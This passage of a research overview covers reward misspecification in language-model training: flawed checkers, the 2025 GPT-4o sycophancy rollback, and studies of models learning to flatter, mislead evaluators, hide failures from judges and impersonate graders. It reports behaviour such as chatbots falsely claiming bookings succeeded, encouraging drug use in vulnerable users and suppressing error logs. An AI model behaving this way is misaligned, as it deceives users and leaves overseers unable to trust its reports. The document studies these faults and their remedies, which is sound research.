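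Wang also proves a limit on the loss from optimising a proxy within a set distance of the starting model. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy's error on the starting model's behaviour. Let C be the largest allowed shift in behaviour, measured by the χ² divergence, which is similar to the KL divergence but gives large shifts more weight. The policy with the highest proxy score then falls short of the best policy within that distance by at most 2σ√C. With σ at 0.1 and C at 4, the loss is at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. There are also pairs of possible worlds in which a learner choosing between two policies without verification must expect to lose at least σ√C/(2√2) in one of them, or 0.07 in this example, however long it trains. A tight limit on movement therefore limits the loss, but it also keeps the policy from moving far towards better answers. The run with the large KL penalty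 ended at 79.8%, well above the copying models and well below those with weighted checks.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about automatic checkers that accept every right answer and some wrong ones. It proves that the complete training record, with every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, looks the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. An alarm based on that record therefore goes off equally often in both cases, and no adjustment based on it is guaranteed to make wrong accepted answers rarer without also suppressing right ones.

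Their experiment trained Qwen2-0.5B, an older model of the same size as Wang's, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that would pass and 40% that would fail. After RL with the flawed checker alone, 99.4% of answers passed but only 2.2% were right. The researchers then added audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really right, and made the errors they found less probable. They adjusted each correction so that, in theory, it did not slow the rise in the pass rate. The share of right answers was 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

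In simpler simulated choice problems, Moya and colleagues found that whether a flawed checker did harm depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When it was 10%, accuracy rose together with the reward. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Wrong answers that pass the check influence each update in proportion to their share, so once they are common, training can make them more common still.

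### Labelling some of the problems

Other work from 2025 and 2026 examines how many problems need a known answer, or label. One label can be used to grade every attempt at its problem, so it is not equivalent to one of Wang's checks.

In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and measured its average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

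| Problems with known answers | Problems without | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000, simply added | 39.2–40.0% |
| 1,000 | 3,000, filtered | 42.6% |
| 4,000 | none | 43.1% |
| 4,000 | 12,000, filtered | 45.6% |
| 45,000 | none | 45.5% |

On problems without a known answer, the model was rewarded for its confidence or for agreement among its answers. Simply adding such problems barely helped. The filter tracks how often the model agrees with its own most common answer during training, and keeps the problems where this rate changes in much the same way as accuracy does on the labelled ones. With 1,000 labels, filtering gained 3.2 points and simple addition at most 0.6, so here, too, the way labels were used mattered a great deal. But the benefit of more labels also shrank fast. Training on 4,000 labelled problems, with no unlabelled ones, came within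 2.4 points of training on 45,000.

Two other methods also reduce the number of labels needed. *GeoMin* (2026) uses a small labelled set to estimate when the model's own grading is reliable, and with 10% of the labels it outperformed training on all of them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) selects the problems most worth labelling.

An uncorrected mixture can work well when the proxy isn't strongly biased towards wrong answers. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used true rewards on 20% of problems in mathematics, question answering and coding. For the other 80%, it used rewards predicted by a small network trained on the labelled problems. With this mixture, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 68.1% on average, compared with 62.7% when trained only on the labelled problems and 70.5% when trained with true rewards on all of them. The corresponding scores for a model with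 3 billion parameters were 77.0%, 75.7% and 79.1%.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on checker errors, helps explain this. If a grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, they multiply the training signal by a constant, 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones leaves 70% of the signal, and training still favours right answers. Wang's copying bonus was a different kind of error, because it depended on what the answer was, and the policy could learn to produce more of the answers that earned it.

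### How far the 5% figure carries

Wang's result comes from one very small model with one planted exploit, on a task the model could mostly do before training. The count of checks also excludes the 4,096 labels used to build the classifier. With those included, the recalibrated version used 5,384 labels, equivalent to 21% of the answers in a run. The version without a proxy needed no classifier labels and reached 97.5% accuracy with about 1,300 checks in all. The classifier labels therefore sped up training but were not necessary for the final accuracy.

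The checker in the experiment never made a mistake. Wang's analysis also covers a checker that errs at random with a known probability η below one half, provided that (verdict − η)/(1 − 2η) replaces the verdict. With η at 0.1, an acceptance counts as 1.125 instead of 1 and a rejection as −0.125 instead of 0, so the random errors cancel out on average. This correction doesn't fix consistent mistakes. If reviewers always accept a certain kind of wrong answer, weighting multiplies their error too, and the policy learns to give answers that reviewers accept, even when those answers are wrong.

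The checks were also random. The correction requires every answer to have a known, nonzero chance of being checked. That chance may vary from answer to answer, as it did in two of Wang's versions. But if reviewers only check tasks they recognise, weighting cannot replace the missing verdicts on the rest.

Even flawless checks on every answer may give a model too little information to learn from. In another of Wang's experiments, the same small model read a log of 16 sensor reports and answered a yes-or-no question that depended on two or three hidden events at once. A single report predicted each event with 90% reliability, but no single report predicted the right answer. When the reward came from checking every final answer, the model solved none of five test worlds, whether the question depended on two events or three. A method that checked 10% of final answers and revealed the hidden events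 behind 25% of them solved eight of ten worlds in each case. Its training cost was less than a fifth as high, assuming that revealing an event costs a tenth as much as checking an answer.

Random checks are weakest against rare failures. Copying soon became so common that a 5% sample caught it constantly. A fault in one answer out of a thousand would occur about 26 times among 25,600 answers, and a 5% sample would catch about one of those on average. The weighted reward would still be right on average, but a single run would have almost no evidence for correcting the fault.

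## User ratings that outweighed the main signal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had started flattering its users. The company had kept the feedback that discouraged flattery but added other training signals, including one based on users' own ratings. The signal that gained influence in ChatGPT therefore also consisted of human judgments, unlike in Wang's arithmetic experiment, where a crude proxy outweighed a small number of true checks.

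### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

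OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail about the training. During RL, several reward signals rate each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The signals and their relative weights shape how the final model behaves.

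The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal was or how much weight each signal had.

OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as safety concerns.

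OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the size of the ratings' contribution is unknown.

### How one signal dilutes another

Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer points out the flaw, and a flattering answer praises the plan. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the user-rating signal, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The reward is the primary score plus w times the user-rating score.

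| Weight of user ratings (w) | Reward, candid | Reward, flattering | Candid answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 12% |

The last column is calculated from the exact solution to the RLHF formula, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often. The primary signal has the same scores and weight in every row, but once w passes 0.6, the model more often gives the answer that users rate higher. That threshold is the gap between the two answers' scores on the primary signal (0.3) divided by the gap between their user ratings (0.5). A signal's influence therefore depends on both its weight and how much its scores differ between answers.

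Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. If developers add one signal with these user scores at a weight of 0.35, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.94 to 0.82, so a team that tested two such signals separately would approve both. With both added, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.13 to 1.08.

Meta has published the weights it gave each reward signal in a similar project. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark an answer with a heart, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and only the weight on hearts varied. Each signal had its own set of prompts, so the weights divided the training effort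 among the signals instead of combining their scores on every answer. The researchers tested the versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that gave hearts the largest weight learned to end conversations unprompted, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues controlled the problem by trying several weights and judged 0.1 a reasonable balance.

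### What the review missed

OpenAI could also have caught the fault in testing before release. Results generally looked good in tests on fixed sets of prompts, as they did in an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well to it, and later described this as the wrong call.

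The A/B test could not independently check the training because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If training makes a model better at earning thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement whether or not the answers are better. The expert testers were the only people known to have applied a different standard, and their view carried less weight because they could not express it as a number.

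*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a more critical account. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The reporters also found that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

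The rollback did not fully solve the problem. The restored version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called the last couple of updates too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not show what the withdrawn update did, because it was live for only a few days and the conversations often lasted weeks or months.

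OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. For training, it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### How strongly human judgments favour agreement

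Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already looked for this bias in the comparisons used for RLHF in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

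In a test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2, a chatbot from 2023, rated a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the false beliefs, so the experiment measured whether they could recognise a falsehood when it was argued well, not whether they enjoyed being agreed with.

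Optimising against this reward model did not always increase sycophancy. Repeating a user's mistake became more common during Claude 2's RL training, but less common when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a condition that helps explain such differences. For the exact solution to the RLHF formula, training makes agreement with a false belief more common on a given prompt if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones.

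This average gives great weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers get 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually persuasive, get 3. Corrections have the higher mean reward, 1 against 0.3. With β at 2, the exponential averages are 1.65 for corrections and 1.35 for agreement, so training reduces sycophancy. With β at 1, the averages are 2.72 and 2.91, so training increases it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the rewards of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

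More recent measurements suggest that the bias varies greatly with who judges and how. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had used, and separated warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgments from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

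For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters are the group most like people rating their own ChatGPT conversations. Their larger gap supports OpenAI's suspicion of user ratings, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and the answers they compare.

### When only a few users reward bad answers

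An average over all users can hide what happens to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards the answers with good ratings and away from those with bad ones.

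When every simulated user could be won over by bad answers, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, a chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage temptations that users described, such as drug use.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users manipulable and gave them background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Good ratings from the rest of the users did not discourage the harmful answers, because those users never received them.

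With 2% of users manipulable, standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change, as the model scored no differently than before training. Adding human preference data on safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

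The experiment used 2024 models and simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. User ratings were the only reward in the basic set-up, whereas GPT-4o still had its primary signal. The results show what a model can learn from such ratings when little else counteracts them, but not how often this happens in deployed chatbots.

### Sycophancy in current models

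Sycophancy remains widespread in 2026. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies messages about 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away. The models included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model offered more arguments for the option the user was leaning towards than against it, and the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the mean sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

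Some of the apparent progress in reducing sycophancy depends on how the user phrases the question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. In five of six model families, the newest releases agreed less when the user added "right?" than when the question was neutral. But when the user first said they had settled on Luna, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. A benchmark that used only the "right?" wording would make it seem that the newer models no longer tend to agree with the user.

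A model's memory of the user increases inappropriate agreement more than OpenAI could establish in 2025. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

Not all sycophancy comes from human ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Models trained only to imitate example answers already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as after preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine cases. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, seldom drop an answer because a user objects, while every model with further training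 does. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, base models gave up correct answers more often than the later versions did. Neither study tested a reward based on users' ratings, so they neither confirm nor rule out OpenAI's explanation, but they do show that removing such a reward would not eliminate sycophancy.

### More feedback of which kind?

More feedback makes a model better only to the extent that the people giving it judge what the developers care about. In the experiments on refreshing reward models, more feedback generally helped. The judge that supplied it also defined success, so every new label was evidence about the true objective. Thumbs-up ratings, by contrast, are evidence about whether a user liked an answer at the time. In the business-plan example, collecting ten times as many ratings would make the scores of 0.4 and 0.9 more precise, but the flattering answer would still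 win at a weight of 1.

OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction faces the same difficulty if the company measures satisfaction by whether people come back. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that testers of the April update were more likely to return each day. At Meta, users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model and people who used a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

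Users do not always want more flattery, though. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people advice on economic decisions from either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot was biased towards each person's initial leaning, but it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by about 0.2 standard deviations. The more sycophantic one did not significantly bring them closer.

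Developers can also use ratings without letting them compete with the primary signal. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. In the business-plan example, developers could count user ratings only for answers with a primary score of at least 0.7. The flattering answer would earn 0.5 and the candid one 0.8 or more, whatever the weight on ratings. This rule depends on the primary signal giving flattery a low score, and the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested often rated persuasive falsehoods too highly.

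## Judges who cannot see or check enough

Judges who sincerely try to say whether an answer is right can still mislead training if they lack the time or information to find out. They review every output, so the amount of feedback doesn't show that anything is missing. The users whose ratings shaped the GPT-4o update, by contrast, were not trying to judge whether answers were right.

### Approval and correctness

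Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and reviewers accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 60% of all answers, and after a round of training they approve 72.5%. The share of right answers may have risen to 81%. It may also have stayed at 50% while the wrong answers became more convincing, so that reviewers now accept 65% of them. Nobody can tell which happened from the approval rate alone, and RL favours whichever way of raising approval is easier to find.

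In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately, before and after RL. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its answer. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

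Each model had 7 billion parameters. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as closely as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

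The judges in the final evaluation were human. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
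|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

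Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained. They had not become careless. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models got better at the task and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than RL itself.

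### How wrong answers became more convincing

Before RL, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot because its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or cited invented, irrelevant evidence. After RL, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and they cited invented statistics or selected passages that seemed to fit. Their reasoning errors were also harder to spot.

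Wrong programs changed in a similar way. They contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for first, and they became harder to read, with more complex control flow and fewer separate functions. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed them all. One program that did so passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

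Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on the RLHF model it did little better than chance.

### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading task. They found that during training the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not identify the right answer. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of the passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, that was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases, so the policy could rarely find it.

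The critics repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. Under the original conditions, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. The policy had learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The critics then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it was about 50% after training.

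In a further run, the critics removed the text again but kept the new model and prompts. The policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests that the older model or its prompts also contributed. The missing text still explains why the policy did not get better at reading.

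Wen and colleagues replied to the critics that they limited the judges' information on purpose, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The first author added that judges in an earlier study did not have the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices, and that the earlier study gave its judges other ways to check an argument.

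The objections do not undermine the human measurements. People with the passage in front of them did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the reading result is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally give the reward model the text it needs. It is better evidence of what a policy learns when its reward can depend only on how an argument sounds.

The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but the critics did not retrain that model. The result still depends on only ten evaluators and a very limited reward signal. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback generally creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly standard RLHF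 acts on that incentive.

### Why hiding a failure can pay

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes a simple model in which a judge sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the judge's preferences as if the judge had seen everything, so the policy learns to maximise how good its work looks to the judge.

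In their simplest example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The judge sees only a log, and the assistant can run the CUDA installation with an option that keeps error messages out of it. The possible outcomes have these values:

- drivers alone: 1
- drivers and CUDA: 11
- drivers, then a CUDA failure that appears in the log: −4
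- drivers, then a CUDA failure that the assistant hides: −5

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log shows only the drivers, the judge thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5), so the judge scores the log at the average, −2. An open failure is worth −4, so hiding it makes the outcome 1 point worse but raises the judge's score by 2 points.

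| What the assistant does after the drivers | True value | Value as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the third policy, although the second is better. With these values, RLHF stops favouring hiding errors only if the judge believes the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6. In simulated training runs, the policy switched at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicts.

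A more suspicious judge can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the judge's suspicion is 90%. The assistant should then stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the judge values a log showing only the drivers at −4.4. RLHF instead selects an open attempt at CUDA, which is worth −2.5 on average, because the judge can then see from the log that the assistant has hidden nothing.

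### Paying to look good

Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and define both by comparing a policy with the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the judge than the best policy does and the judge overestimates its value by more on average. It shows overjustification if it is worth less than the best policy and the judge underestimates its value by less on average.

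They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and the best one would not look best to the judge, then the selected policy must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. For any policy, the apparent value minus the true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the selected policy than for the best one, because the selected policy looks better but is worth less. The selected policy must therefore have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

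In a second example, an assistant works to make a success visible. It has installed the programming language Python and can try to install NumPy, a mathematics package. A failure always appears in the log, but a success appears only if the assistant asks for a detailed log, which the judge dislikes. If Python alone is worth 0, a success without the detailed log is worth 5, a success with it 4, and a failure −1. The installation succeeds half the time. When the log mentions only Python, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy is there too, and so values that log at 10% of 5, or 0.5.

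| What the assistant does after Python | True value | Value as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 |

RLHF selects the long log. If the judge is instead trusting and puts the chance of a quiet success at 90%, they value a log that mentions only Python at 4.5. The assistant then does best by not installing NumPy and letting the judge assume it is installed.

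### When it helps to model the judge's view

If developers know what the judge believes on seeing each log, they can sometimes correct for it. In the NumPy example, they can work out the values of a visible failure and of Python alone from the judge's comparisons of other logs, which leaves only the value v of a quiet success unknown. The judge values the log that mentions only Python at 0.5 and believes there is a 10% chance that it came from a quiet success, so 0.1 × v + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 and v is 5. Training on the corrected values selects the quiet installation.

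The same method can fail in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. Both kinds of success are worth 11, but the judge's choices reveal only their average. If the judge thinks them equally likely, values of 21 with error messages off and 1 with them on fit every comparison as well as the true values do. A system that learned those values would hide errors, because hiding them would appear to be worth 8 on average, compared with −1.5 for logging them.

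Lang and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the judge's beliefs cannot rule out changes to the values that cancel out in all the judge's expectations. If the only such change is adding the same constant to every value, the feedback determines which policy is best, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. In their four simulated tests, standard RLHF never chose the best policy, while the corrected method chose it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that information was missing in that test too.

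The correction also requires developers to know what a judge believes about every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which is also theoretical, proposes a simpler description in which the judge has beliefs only about certain features of the AI's behaviour. In the reading experiment, a better model of the judge would not have helped much, because developers who knew that the reward model lacked the passage would still not know what the passage contained.

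### Letting the judge see what happens next

Some recent experiments give the judge more information and then measure what training produces. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that knew the features of three products, while the customer had to rely on what the assistant said. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price.

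When a simulated customer rated the conversation straight away, satisfaction rose during training, but the true value fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant falsely claimed that two of the televisions had it. When the simulated customer instead made the purchase and saw a simulated outcome before giving a rating, satisfaction and true value rose together, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions had 8K.

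The method works because the assistant's claims do not affect the simulated outcome. Making a customer expect 8K does not change what the simulated television can do, so the assistant gains nothing by creating false expectations, even if the simulation contains errors. A language model played the customer throughout training. In a separate study, real users of the assistants trained with simulated outcomes made better choices and were more satisfied.

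### Giving the judge a critic

For many tasks nobody can simulate the outcome, so developers may try to help the judge examine the work itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, provided the reward by judging each solution without seeing the known answer. In some runs, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's.

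| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The larger difference came later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell from its peak while the reward kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Well before the halfway point, about 90% of solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

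In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy but also produced a critic that misled the judge with spurious objections.

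A critic also has to know something the judge does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, looking only at the judge's verdicts, not at training. In three pairs, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with letting the solver argue alone. In the other two, it gave no benefit. The critics in those pairs were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, and the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had given an opinion.

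## Feedback only on the tasks people can judge

For harder tasks, developers may have no usable human verdicts. They can still train a system on the tasks people can judge and rely on it to behave well on the others. However, as in the office assistant example, the reward does not determine what the system does on those other tasks. In some experiments the system learned a goal nobody intended, and in others it did about as well on hard tasks as if it had trained on them.

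### A coin that never moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the bad outcome in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

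The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still coped well with the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agents had learned to go right.

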